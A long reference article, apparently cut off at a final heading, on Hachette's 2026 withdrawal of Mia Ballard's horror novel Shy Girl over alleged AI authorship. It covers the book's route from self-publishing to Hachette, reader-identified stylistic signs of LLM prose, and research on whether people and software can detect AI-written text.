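# Hachette's withdrawal of Mia Ballard's novel Shy Girl over alleged AI authorship

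## How novels reached publishers, and how the trade saw AI, before the case

*Shy Girl* is a horror novel by Mia Ballard in which a man keeps an indebted woman captive and makes her behave like a dog. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition and withdrew the UK one, after readers and then the New York Times pointed to evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) had written much of the text. Ballard denies using AI and says that someone who edited the book did. The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*, said the book appeared to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

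### Two routes to publication

Five companies, known as the Big Five, dominate trade publishing in the US: Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Macmillan. Each divides its books among imprints, which are named lists with their own editors. Novelists normally approach these companies through a literary agent.

A writer finishes the manuscript and then pitches it to several agents, which is called querying. Dorn (2026) explains in *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* that an agent who thinks the book could succeed then takes the author through rounds of edits to the story, structure and sentences. The book goes "on submission" only after these edits, when the agent offers it to editors at publishing houses. An editor who wants it still has to persuade colleagues at an acquisitions meeting. The process is slow and most writers are rejected, but by the end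 at least two professionals have read the manuscript closely, and one has usually worked on it with the author for some time.

Agents now do a larger share of that work. Dorn writes that publishing houses once did their own developmental editing, but that agencies now have to deliver a nearly publishable book to make a sale. An anonymous employee of a corporate publisher told Dorn that layoffs had fallen mostly on managing editors and copy editors. That is one person's account, but the romance novelist Jasmine Guillory had made a similar complaint in 2025. In Ideastream's *More than 70 writers send open letter about AI to literary publishers*, she said that editors and copy editors were swamped and that assistants were not getting the mentoring they needed.

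Self-publishing skips these steps. The author uploads a file to a service, most often Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), sets a price and puts the book on sale. Amazon removes books that break its content rules but does not judge whether a novel is good enough to publish, and listing one costs almost nothing. Many authors also enrol their books in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service whose members borrow from a shared catalogue. US authors self-published more than 3.5 million titles in 2025, up 38.7 percent in a year, while traditional publishers released 642,242, according to figures from the data company Bowker in Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026). The number of distinct works is smaller because Bowker counts ISBNs, the identifying numbers on books, and the hardback, paperback and e-book of a novel each need one.

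### Why publishers bought books that were already on sale

For years publishers avoided self-published novels, but that changed quickly. *The Self-Publishing to Traditional Publisher Deal Surge of 2025* (2026), by book coach Heather Garbo for Write Your Next Chapter, reports 4 fiction deals with self-published authors in 2021, 26 in 2024 and 66 in 2025, based on announcements on the trade site Publishers Marketplace. The 2025 deals covered at least 131 books, most of them romance or romantasy (romance set in a fantasy world). Garbo counted only announcements that used the term "self-published", so the true figures are probably higher. The 66 deals she found for 2025 were only 3 percent of that year's fiction deals.

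Self-published books attracted publishers because they came with evidence of demand. In The Bookseller's *Why SFF imprints are surfing the self-publishing wave*, Anne Perry, publisher of the imprint Arcadia, calls the videos, star ratings and reader reviews around a self-published book "proof of concept". In Perry's example, an editor who once could not convince an acquisitions meeting that there was a market for minotaur romances can now show colleagues a video with a million views. Ciara Finan, an agent at Curtis Brown, compares a book's ratings on Amazon with those on the review site Goodreads, and thinks such numbers are a good guide to what will get through the meeting. Publishers also track sales directly. One of the Big Five maintains a panel of daily figures for about 500,000 Amazon e-books, which covers roughly 95 percent or more of the e-book market's daily unit sales. *Generative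 AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from this panel.

Publishers also valued self-published books because they could release them quickly, without waiting for the author to write them. The Transworld and FairyLoot partnership brought out Sable Sorensen's *Dire Bound* three months after announcing the deal. Fans tend to follow a book to its new publisher, often buying a handsome hardback of something they first borrowed on Kindle Unlimited. The model success was Olivie Blake's *The Atlas Six*, which Blake self-published through KDP in 2020 and Tor won two years later in an auction against six rivals.

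All of these signals measure how many people bought, liked or talked about a book, not how the author produced the text. When an agent handles the sale, as Finan does for several self-published authors, at least one professional outside the publishing house has read the book. *Shy Girl* did not have that outside reading, because Wildfire, a Hachette imprint in the UK, bought it directly from Ballard when it was already at the top of Amazon's horror chart. Dorn describes such purchases as an established practice but still a rare way into traditional publishing, and says agents also scan Kindle Unlimited for promising work.

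### What a large language model does

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, including books. During training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training process slightly adjusts its internal settings whenever the prediction is poor. To write new text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

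Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, let users converse with an LLM by typing instructions, called prompts. A prompt can ask for a new chapter, or it can include a chapter the user has already written and ask the LLM to make it tenser or funnier. The printed results may look much the same, which is a large part of why arguments about AI in novels are so hard to settle.

This reference uses three terms for what a writer might do with such a tool:

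- **AI-generated text** is wording that an LLM produced, even if a person then changed it lightly. A writer types a one-line premise, asks for a chapter, pastes in the result and alters a few names.
- **AI-edited text** is wording that a person wrote first and an LLM then rewrote or polished. A writer drafts a love scene, asks a chatbot to sharpen the dialogue and keeps the chatbot's version.
- **AI-assisted work** is a person's own writing, with AI used for research, ideas, feedback or correction. A writer asks a chatbot where the plot sags, then fixes it without using any of the chatbot's sentences.

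People in the trade disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable, and they differ most over how to classify AI-edited text. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require self-publishers to disclose AI-generated content, which includes text that an AI tool created even if it was substantially edited afterward. But if the author wrote the text and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and doesn't require disclosure. On a plain reading, an author could have an LLM rephrase every sentence of a finished novel without having to tell Amazon. Josh Bernoff, a ghostwriter, would be much stricter, and his standard would exclude that novel. He told Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, that an author who used AI for research deserves more consideration, but that one whose manuscript contains direct output from an AI tool should be ruled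 out.

Ballard's defence falls in this disputed area. Ballard says the writing was original and a friend used AI while editing it, without Ballard's knowledge, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). If so, at least part of *Shy Girl* would be AI-edited.

An AI detector is software that, according to its makers, can estimate how much of a text, if any, an LLM wrote. The Week's *When bots write books* cites claims for two popular detectors: 99 percent accuracy for GPTZero, and one false positive (a human-written text wrongly marked as AI-generated) in 10,000 for Pangram. It also reports that critics consider such tools deeply flawed.

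### What the trade had already seen

AI-written submissions became a problem for magazines first. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions because chatbots had written so many of the stories it was receiving. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told Fortune (2023) that these were "not skillfully written submissions" and that their senders had no hope of selling them. The stories were bad enough to recognise, but their volume was a problem because somebody still had to open each one.

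That September, Amazon began requiring disclosure of AI-generated content. Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles* reported that the company then capped self-publishers at three new titles a day. The cap still allowed each of them more than a thousand books a year. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing numbers and wanted to guard against abuse.

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), an NBER summary of research by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel. Their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), estimates that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower figures for self-published genre fiction. They ran 14,419 e-books published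 between January 2023 and March 2026 through an AI detector, which flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20 percent of the books and a smaller share in another 17 percent. Reimers and Waldfogel tested short previews of e-books of every kind, while Chakrabarty and colleagues tested complete texts of fiction. Both estimates depend on detection software and are subject to its errors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of early sales, 12.1 percent, than of titles. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing to about a fifth by the second quarter of 2026, so a place on an Amazon chart did not show that a person had written the book. Of the eight genre groups in the sample, AI text appeared latest and was least common in the one containing fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. An editor buying horror in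 2025 perhaps had less cause for suspicion than one buying romance. But none of these measurements existed in 2025. The trade had only anecdotes, and the most embarrassing ones came from romance.

#### Chatbot replies left in novels

In May 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a self-published romance by Lena McDonald, found the sentence "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style" in the middle of a chapter three scene between the heroine and a dragon prince. J. Bree is a bestselling author in the same field. 404 Media reported in *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* that it bought a copy and found the sentence gone, though readers' screenshots survived in the book's reviews. The line was the chatbot's reply, which the author, or whoever prepared the file, had pasted in with the story, though news coverage generally called it a prompt.

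At least two other books that year were published with chatbot text left in them. Tangermann reports in *Readers Annoyed When Fantasy Novel Accidentally Leaves AI Prompt in Published Version* that K.C. Crowne's *Dark Obsession* contained the words "Here's an enhanced version of your passage, making Elena more relatable", and that a printed book by Rania Faris included a chatbot's opinion that a passage was "already quite strong" but needed tightening. Crowne, who had 171 titles on Amazon, admitted to uploading the wrong draft and said that AI only occasionally helped with brainstorming or writer's block.

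A stray chatbot reply is about the most direct evidence of AI use there is, since it all but proves that a chatbot handled the passage beside it. It shows much less about the rest of the book, and it doesn't settle whether the chatbot wrote the passage or only edited it. The phrase "your passage" suggests that Crowne supplied a draft for a chatbot to edit, but a chatbot could have written that draft too.

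Crowne's reviews on Goodreads were still mostly favourable. Krista Ball, a Canadian novelist, was amazed that none of Crowne's early readers had mentioned the leftover text, and wondered whether some of them were only skimming. Agents and editors had started to rely on reader ratings, but in this case the ratings did not reflect the presence of a chatbot's message to the author in the middle of a novel.

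#### What agents were receiving

In the summer of 2025, six literary agents discussed AI for Arnold-Ratliff's *The Writer in the Machine* (2025). Most said they had received no query letter or manuscript they suspected came from a chatbot. An exception was Ian Bonaparte of Janklow & Nesbit, who represents a book attacking the AI industry and kept getting AI-generated pitches for books praising it.

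Others saw far more. Joe Biel, founder of the small press Microcosm, told Friedman that AI-generated material came in every day, and that some established authors had used AI and denied it. Vicky Weber, an agent, asks about AI on the online form through which writers send queries, and the form had blocked about 25 people who answered yes. Weber doesn't object to writers brainstorming with a chatbot, and tells them they may answer no. Weber turns away AI-generated text because publishers won't buy work they may be unable to copyright. Blocked writers can go back and change their answer, so the figure covers only those who were honest about using AI. By April 2026, two agents had told Dorn that AI-written submissions had increased.

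The agents who had seen no AI-written submissions may have been lucky or well protected by their reputations, or they may have missed some. Pamela Malpas, another of the six, thought it didn't matter whether agents could spot AI, because they now had to wonder about everything they received.

#### The open letter of June 2025

In late June 2025, more than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane, Lauren Groff and Gregory Maguire, published an open letter on Lit Hub, *Against AI*, calling on the Big Five and all other American publishers to promise "that they will never release books that were created by machines". More than 1,100 people added their names within a day, according to Michigan Public's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*.

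The signatories wanted seven pledges from publishers. Publishers would not openly or secretly publish books written with AI tools built on authors' work, and they would not invent authors, or let real ones use pseudonyms, to sell AI-generated books. They also would not use such AI in design, replace staff with it, create jobs overseeing its output, or turn copy editors into monitors of it. For audiobooks, they would hire only human narrators.

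The letter's timing had to do with two rulings that same week, in which federal judges sided with the AI companies Anthropic and Meta in copyright cases over the use of books to train LLMs. Rioghnach Robinson, a novelist and one of the letter's organisers, concluded that publishers were now the next and possibly the last line of defence. Robinson feared that without a pledge, publishers might generate their own titles to compete with their authors. Guillory, who also signed, had been hearing about AI-made covers and machine translations. When NPR asked the Big Five for a response, only Simon & Schuster answered before the deadline. It said that it took the concerns seriously and was protecting its authors' intellectual property, but it did not take up any of the seven pledges.

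Robinson and the other signatories expected machine-made books to come from publishers themselves. None of the seven pledges committed a publisher to checking for AI use in a manuscript that came from outside, under a real author's name and with thousands of existing readers.

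## From self-published book to Hachette's list, February to November 2025

### The novel and its author

Gia, the narrator of *Shy Girl*, is in her thirties, has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and has lost her accounting job. About to lose her apartment too, she joins a sugar dating site, where wealthy people pay for companionship, and meets Nathan. He offers to clear her debts if she will be his dog for eight hours a day, wearing a collar, drinking from a bowl and sleeping in a cage. The deal lets her go home afterwards, but Nathan soon locks her up full-time. Over years of captivity she grows fur, claws and fangs, and eventually she kills him and escapes into the wild on all fours.

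Orbit's *Acquisition Announcement* describes the book as "fem-gore", a kind of bloody horror about women's anger, and recommends it to fans of Rachel Yoder's *Nightbitch*. Publishers Weekly's trade review, *Shy Girl* (2026), is less favorable and calls the novel a simplified blend of *Nightbitch* and Emma Donoghue's *Room*.

Little about Ballard is public. The three-sentence biography on Hachette Book Group's *Mia Ballard* page describes her as an American poet and fiction writer who loves horror, writes about "feminine rage" and lives in Northern California with her partner and dog. In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (2026), Thad McIlroy, the publishing consultant who brought the story to the New York Times, reports finding no website, no contact details and only brief comments on a few social media sites.

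*Shy Girl* was Ballard's second novel. The first, *Sugar*, is about a femme fatale in 1970s suburbia, and Goodreads dates it to October 2024. According to *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*, in the books newsletter litlaughluv, *Sugar* gained a cult following and more than 3,000 Goodreads ratings. The Post (2026) also mentions a novella, *We All Rot Eventually*.

### From upload to bookshop in nine months

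Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), though Goodreads gives the date as March 1. It soon overtook *Sugar*. By March 2026 it had more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.52 stars out of five. That average includes ratings from people who read the book after the AI accusations had spread, so it is a poor guide to what an editor would have seen in the spring of 2025. When the book had roughly 4,150 ratings, about two thirds of them were four or five stars. By then or soon afterwards, nearly 41,000 Goodreads users had marked it as a book they wanted to read.

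Wildfire, which belongs to Hachette UK's Headline division, announced its deal in June. Areen Ali, the commissioning editor who bought the book, told The Bookseller it had been a pleasure "to work with Mia on refining her brilliant novel", a remark McIlroy quotes. No agent brokered the sale. Ali had bought a self-published success before, the Nytefall trilogy by the "TikTok sensation" Chloe C. Peñaranda, and Wildfire reissued its first volume with two new chapters. But Peñaranda had agents on both sides of the Atlantic, according to The Bookseller's *Wildfire falls for dark romantasy series by Scottish TikTok sensation*.

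On July 30 the American imprint Orbit announced that it would publish the book in April 2026 on its Run For It list. Angelica Chong, an editor at Orbit, had bought the North American rights from Rebecca Folland at Wildfire, a sister company that had already accepted the novel.

According to litlaughluv, the self-published edition disappeared from Amazon a few weeks before readers learned of the deal, and second-hand copies sold at inflated prices. Wildfire's paperback went on sale on November 6, 2025, at £14.99, and some North American readers ordered it from Britain rather than wait until April.

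*Shy Girl* had sold 1,800 print copies in the UK by March 2026, according to NielsenIQ BookData figures published by the New York Times and quoted in SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*. That is few compared with the 41,000 people who wanted to read it, but the figure excludes e-books, and many of the book's keenest readers had probably already read the self-published edition. It also covers only about four months of UK sales, before the American release that Orbit was counting on.

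### The complaint about the cover

The first public dispute over *Shy Girl* concerned its cover. Ballard's original edition showed a dog from *Dreamer*, a painting by Whyn Lewis that Ballard had found on Pinterest and used without permission. litlaughluv reports that Lewis asked Ballard to remove the book from all retail sites. The request came at about the time of the Hachette announcement. Many readers at first thought it was why the book had vanished from Amazon, and some withdrew their recommendations.

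Two other newsletter writers, the novelist Lincoln Michel in Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* and Foster (2026) in *Tried by Algorithm*, also say that Ballard admitted using the painting without credit. The three accounts don't establish how the matter ended between Ballard and Lewis.

Hachette gave the book new cover art, which litlaughluv considers heavily inspired by the painting. If Wildfire knew about the complaint, it had good reason to ask Ballard where the rest of the book came from. The redesign doesn't show that it knew, since publishers commonly put new covers on self-published books. An uncredited picture isn't evidence of who wrote the text, although Foster argues that it made readers quicker to believe the later accusations.

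### What Hachette's editors changed

To find out whether Hachette had reprinted Ballard's file unchanged, McIlroy borrowed the self-published edition through an interlibrary loan at the San Francisco Public Library and compared it with Wildfire's. He found copy edits throughout the text he compared, a new section called "Before: Beverly's Story", and a short story, "Harold", printed after the novel.

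McIlroy thinks the copy edits matter most. A copy editor works line by line, so at least one person had gone through the whole novel for Hachette before November 2025, and the company still published it. If Hachette had reprinted the text unchanged, it could have said that nobody there had examined it closely, though McIlroy calls this a weak excuse.

That inference is fair but easy to overstate. A copy editor corrects spelling, grammar and inconsistencies. An editor at an earlier stage normally judges whether the prose is good and whether a scene belongs in the book. Michel, who admits having no inside knowledge, suspects that this earlier stage hardly happened and that the book got perhaps only "a copyedit and proofs for typos". Ali's comment about "refining" the novel suggests more thorough editing, but editors tend to talk that way in deal announcements. McIlroy gives no count or examples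 of the changes, so it remains unclear how thoroughly the book was edited.

The page counts don't help much either. The self-published paperback had 248 pages and Wildfire's had 352, but NetGalley lists Orbit's edition at 352 pages and the Publishers Weekly review lists it at 256. Layout could explain much of the difference.

If McIlroy's description is right, Wildfire printed most of the wording Ballard had uploaded in February. Any AI-generated or AI-edited text in the self-published book would then have carried over into the Hachette edition with its punctuation corrected.

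Any signs of AI that some readers had spotted in *Shy Girl* by January 2026 were not obvious to everyone who read novels for a living. SHuSH, the newsletter of the Canadian publisher Sutherland House, reprints the first two paragraphs and calls it unimaginable that an editor at Hachette read them and wanted the book. But Hachette UK's *Shy Girl* page carries praise from six horror writers and reviewers, including Meg Smitherman, who singled out the "lyrical prose". The Portobello Bookshop's page adds praise from two bestselling novelists, Hannah Whitten and Olivie Blake. Blake's *The Atlas Six* had been the model for deals of this kind. Blurbs are unpaid favours, and the people who write them don't check a manuscript for its origins. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, who was not doing a favour, disliked the book but did not mention AI in a review dated January 27, 2026.

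### Whether Hachette saw the accusations before it bought the book

McIlroy argues that readers had already pointed out signs of AI in the prose, so Hachette did not need to detect them itself, and that it "strains credulity" to suppose nobody connected with the book there knew. The reasoning is that a publisher buys a self-published novel mainly because people are talking about it online, so somebody must have looked at what they were saying. SHuSH agrees and calls the company "hugely incurious". Foster asks whether anyone at Hachette read the manuscript before buying it, or whether the company relied entirely on the social media numbers.

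Wildfire probably had three or four months of reader comments to look at before it acquired the book, and perhaps less, which is a shorter period than this argument implies. McIlroy places the first accusations five or six months before Hachette "announced that it was publishing the book", and he cites Orbit's announcement of July 30. That puts them in late January or February 2025, around the time the book came out. (Some readers had advance copies, so a complaint slightly before release is possible.) But Wildfire had announced its own deal in June, and Ali was already talking about work done on the text. SHuSH repeats the interval as about six months before Hachette's *acquisition*, which must be too long.

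It is also unclear how much attention the accusations drew in those months. Foster says that early Goodreads reviews flagged the prose as AI-generated, and in February 2026 McIlroy received a link to a year-old Reddit thread. But litlaughluv's timeline, which follows the book closely from the start, shows readers arguing about the cover in 2025 and about AI only from January 2026. The best-known Reddit post, by someone who claimed to be a book editor, also dates from January 2026, too late to have warned Wildfire.

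McIlroy's own experience weakens his argument a little, because it suggests that an editor could also have missed the allegations. He follows AI in publishing for a living and had not heard of them until February 2026. When he asked Jane Friedman, she said the story had only been "floating in [her] periphery".

But neither of them was selling the book. Hachette UK's page for it quotes seven five-star comments, among them "Mia Ballard writes like she's peeling off skin", and NetGalley's British listing presents some of the same lines as "reader love". Somebody had evidently gone through readers' reactions to choose them. This is perhaps the best support for McIlroy's view, though a marketing department could have picked the quotations well after the contract, at any time before November. Someone at Hachette probably came across an accusation before the UK edition went on sale, but it is much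 harder to say whether Ali or anyone else had seen one before agreeing to buy the book.

Michel offers a more ordinary explanation for how the novel got through. When American publishers acquire a book that is already published, they rarely edit it much, so Orbit had little occasion to study the text. Publishers also want to release their edition before the book's audience runs out, as it may. Every month of revisions costs money, and a rival may buy the book in the meantime. According to SHuSH, this turns big publishers into "dumb pipes", a telecom term for networks that carry data without adding anything to it.

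This explains why nobody reworked the prose, but it doesn't really answer McIlroy's complaint that Hachette failed to read the comments. Reading them would have taken an afternoon. Deciding what to do next would have been harder, though the obvious step was to ask Ballard. An anonymous reader's suspicion proves nothing, and a publisher that dropped every author accused of using AI would wrong some of them.

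It is not publicly known whether anyone at Hachette asked Ballard if she had used AI. Hachette told the New York Times that its practice is to require original submissions and ask authors to disclose whether they use AI in writing. It has not said what Wildfire asked Ballard in the spring of 2025, whether the question was in writing, or what she answered. SHuSH raises the point but doesn't have the answer. It is also not known whether Orbit asked Ballard anything itself or relied on Wildfire.

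If Ballard's account of the editing is true, she could honestly have answered no had Wildfire asked whether she had used AI. Only a question about everyone who had worked on the manuscript could have prompted her to check with the editor.

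## The signs of AI that readers found in the text, January 2026

Some readers had suspected AI since *Shy Girl* first went on sale, but they did not make a detailed case until January 2026, about two months after Wildfire's paperback reached British shops. Relying on the prose alone, readers listed stylistic features that people take as signs of AI-generated text and argued that the book had too many of them for a human author.

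### The Reddit post and the video

The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* traces the allegations to a long Reddit post by herendethelesson, who claimed to know the habits of LLMs and individual authors from reading them. The user called *Shy Girl* the "first public, big, *obvious* AI novel" and pointed to its lists, scents and em-dashes. Natalie Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, summarises a Reddit post by a self-described book editor, probably the same person. The editor complained that almost every noun had an adjective, many actions came with similes, descriptions came in threes and certain words recurred.

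Wall dates the post to mid-2025, which is almost certainly too early. Foster quotes the editor expressing disgust that a large company had already published the book, "at least in the UK", and the UK edition did not come out until November.

Nobody could check the editor's credentials, and the post included another possible explanation: "If it isn't AI, she's a terrible writer." The thread drew more than 300 comments. Some were guarded; Kirkus Reviews quoted one that began "I strongly suspect". According to Foster, the early Goodreads reviewers had complained of flat style, repeated phrases and an inconsistent voice, and many inferred AI from those faults alone. Those faults are weaker evidence than the editor's list, since plenty of poor novels share them.

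The video by Frankie, who runs the YouTube book channel frankie's shelf, reached far more people. Frankie titled it "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop" and spent two hours and forty minutes going through the novel line by line. SHuSH dates the video to January 29, while Jezebel's *The Book Publishing World Is Discovering That AI Is Already Inside* (2026) says mid-January. Counter Craft reported 1.2 million views on March 20, the day after news of the cancellation broke, so most of those views probably came before the news. SHuSH counted 1,369,677 about a week later, and by April the total had passed 1.5 million, according to The Post's *'Shy Girl' controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* (2026).

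Frankie's examples, as reported by the Post, include a group of three used to describe the position of a door latch, and "baffling formatting". Jezebel adds a fixation on humming and on silence that is loud, stretches or "wraps like a noose". It also mentions a recurring sentence pattern in which the narrator rules out two things and then names a third ("No this, no that: just this"). Frankie also noticed that the book was full of conceptual mistakes but had almost no spelling or grammar errors. This is one of the better observations in the video, because writers who are careless about meaning are usually careless about spelling too.

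In a comment under the video, Ballard denied using AI and said that Hachette's edition did not have the formatting problems. The novelist chandlerks, who bought both editions but did not check every page, wrote in *Dog Eat Dog* that Hachette appeared to have changed little, if any, of the original wording.

The most repeated statistic is how often the book uses the word "sharp". Jezebel says it appears hundreds of times and on every page. A Reddit commenter quoted by the Daily Dot counted 186 uses. In the 248-page self-published paperback, that would be about three uses every four pages, which is a lot, but less than Jezebel suggests.

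### The opening paragraphs

SHuSH reprints the first two paragraphs of the novel, about 200 words in eight sentences. Gia, who already has fur, is wearing a pink dress and frilly socks when a man comes in smelling of drink and carrying a cake. Most of the alleged signs of AI appear in the passage, though some are less common than the accusers imply.

The claim about adjectives is the least accurate. Only nine of the passage's roughly 47 nouns have an adjective directly in front of them, as in "cruel lover" and "sour stink". The passage seems more crowded with adjectives because others follow their nouns, often in pairs. The tulle of the dress is "brittle and sharp", and Gia's ache is "low and rhythmic". An LLM might well write this way, but so might a new novelist afraid of sounding plain, or a poet, which is how Ballard's publisher describes her.

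The complaint about similes is much better supported. Eight sentences contain four similes, including "like a thousand tiny teeth" and "like plastic dipped in sugar", and at least four metaphors, or about one comparison every 25 words. The man "enters like a storm", a cliché that any tired writer might use and that LLMs learned from human books.

Each of the first six sentences also makes a plain statement and then restates part of it in a grander noun phrase after a comma. The tight bows become "a quiet violence made beautiful" and the socks "a whisper of innocence". An LLM could easily repeat this pattern because it bases each new word on the text so far. Once the pattern appears in one sentence, it is more likely to appear in the next. Scientific American suggests that models may prime themselves in this way with words they use repeatedly. People also repeat sentence patterns, often without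 noticing them in their own drafts.

There is one clear group of three, in which Gia is a thing shaped "for looking, for praise, for command". Orators used that device long before computers existed, and a single example proves nothing. "Sharp" appears in the second sentence, and "brittle" describes the tulle and, in the next paragraph, the air.

Some of the images don't make sense. Tulle is a fine net fabric that can be stiff and scratchy, but it bends instead of snapping, so "brittle" is the wrong word. One sentence describes the dress as a set of teeth and then as a lover. The bows pull so hard that they stretch Gia's head. An LLM has no experience of wearing tulle, and it can combine words that often appear in similar contexts without producing a coherent picture. But a person writing quickly for mood might also choose "brittle" for its sound.

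The passage has two possible gaps in logic. The cake is "too perfect to hold", although the man is holding it, and he says that bruises "shouldn't happen if the socks are there", as if socks prevented bruises. The cake line looks like a slip. The sock line could be deliberate, even good characterisation, because an abuser might believably invent a nonsensical rule and blame his victim when it fails. How readers interpret the sock line probably depends on whether they already suspect AI.

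The book has larger gaps later on. chandlerks points out that Gia reassures a friend by listing risks and ways to reduce them, but takes no precautions. Gia's severe OCD also mostly disappears once the captivity begins. As Gia turns into a dog, the narration stays as articulate as before.

chandlerks concludes that an LLM wrote most of the prose and that Ballard probably came up with the plot and characters. The reason is unusual. chandlerks had not catalogued Frankie's patterns and hardly noticed them while reading, but found that the prose could be compressed with little loss. When Gia sees a cage and asks whether Nathan has a dog, for example, a stretch of text separates the question from the answer and adds nothing new. chandlerks admits having no proof and little confidence in this view, and might not have reached it without knowing about the controversy.

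### Whether LLM prose has a recognisable style

Readers who cited these signs assumed that LLMs write differently from people, and Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They took 12,000 human texts, including fiction, news, academic writing and scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3), asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next. This controls for subject and genre better than comparing unrelated texts.

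The researchers measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") about twice as often as people did, and joined words or phrases in pairs nearly twice as often. A program trained on these features had to decide whether each passage came from a human or from one of the six models. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. It mistook 4.2 percent of the LLM passages for human writing and 9.8 percent of the human passages for LLM writing.

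The opening of *Shy Girl* has some of these features. It contains six participial clauses, such as "yanking the skin", and three pairs of adjectives joined by "and". It has few nominalisations and lacks the dense, noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues consider typical of LLMs. Two paragraphs are too short a sample to draw a conclusion from, and the right comparison would be with other first-person, present-tense literary horror.

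The study gives less support to lists of suspicious words. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "tapestry" 155 times and "palpable" 95 times, but Reinhart and colleagues note that such words are unremarkable in fiction. This makes a horror novel harder to judge by its vocabulary than a news report, where these words stand out.

The evidence on repetition is mixed as well. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than LLMs. But *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, which compared creative writing, found that in one group of texts, those of middling originality, the LLM pieces had about twice the lexical diversity of the human ones. The findings may be compatible, since a model can vary its words within a short piece and still repeat many of them in the next. If someone generated a novel a chapter at a time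 in separate chats, the model would have no record of how often it had already used "sharp". That could plausibly explain the 186 uses, but they could also come from an author who likes the word.

### Whether readers can recognise it

The best evidence in the Reddit editor's favour comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). They hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from publications such as the New York Times and half written by LLMs for the same headlines. For each article, the readers decided whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence and explained their reasons.

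In the first batch of 60 articles, four readers who didn't use LLMs for writing did little better than chance. They caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also marked about 52 percent of the human ones as AI. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used LLMs for writing tasks caught 93 percent and wrongly marked about 4 percent of the human articles as AI. Russell and colleagues found that the majority verdict of these five was wrong about only one of the full 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or written to seem human.

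These five were not typical frequent users. One had stood out in a pilot, and the other four were the only ones to pass two rounds of screening, from a group of ten people with backgrounds in writing or editing. Screening inflates their scores on the first batch, but their skill is real, because their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 240 articles that followed.

Individual readers were also less reliable than the group. One of the five wrongly marked 30 percent of the human-written articles as AI in the batch that used Anthropic's Claude. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught only 17 percent of the articles by OpenAI's newer o1-pro model. When Russell and colleagues told that model to avoid known signs of AI writing, the same reader caught none of its articles.

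The Reddit editor may have had the relevant experience, but the five readers in the study judged each text without knowing what the others thought, and people had written half the articles. Many people who joined the Reddit thread or watched the video, by contrast, already knew what they were supposed to find. Three hundred comments in such a thread are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Foster makes a similar point about confirmation bias, but also writes with AI tools and has followed the case with that in mind.

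The inexperienced readers mistook almost any fancy or uncommon word for a sign of AI, which would count against any novelist with an ornate style. The experienced readers knew which words LLMs overused, but they cited vocabulary in about 31 percent of their false accusations, usually because a human journalist had used a word like "crucial" or "delve".

The study includes little evidence about fiction. In a pilot, Russell and colleagues used 30 stories from a Reddit writing forum and matching AI versions. The four inexperienced readers caught 62.5 percent of the AI stories, and the published averages imply that the one experienced reader caught about 97 percent. But many of the differences were superficial ones that nobody would expect in a finished novel, such as human writers typing "u" for "you" or writing in capitals.

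Russell and Iyyer studied fiction again in *StoryScope*, a 2026 paper with two other researchers. They compared human and AI stories of about 5,000 words by plot, theme and point of view, and could tell the two apart accurately. The AI stories tended to over-explain their themes and follow tidy, single-track plots, while the human stories handled time in more complicated ways. *Shy Girl* explains its theme in the third sentence, where Gia calls herself "a pet", and chandlerks describes its plot as one big arc. But chandlerks thought the plot was the part most likely to be Ballard's own, because it was so strange.

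Most of these experiments compare text written entirely by a person with text written entirely by a machine. Ballard says that someone else used AI to edit the book, and the signs readers found may not distinguish AI editing from AI authorship. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when LLMs revised people's essays, even edits meant to be minimal increased adjective use by 40 to 87 percent. An LLM could therefore have added many of the adjectives to a draft that Ballard wrote. The same edits cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. The novel's opening fits that pattern less well because it is full of "I" and "my", although a first-person story needs those words more than an essay does.

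### Why the signs date

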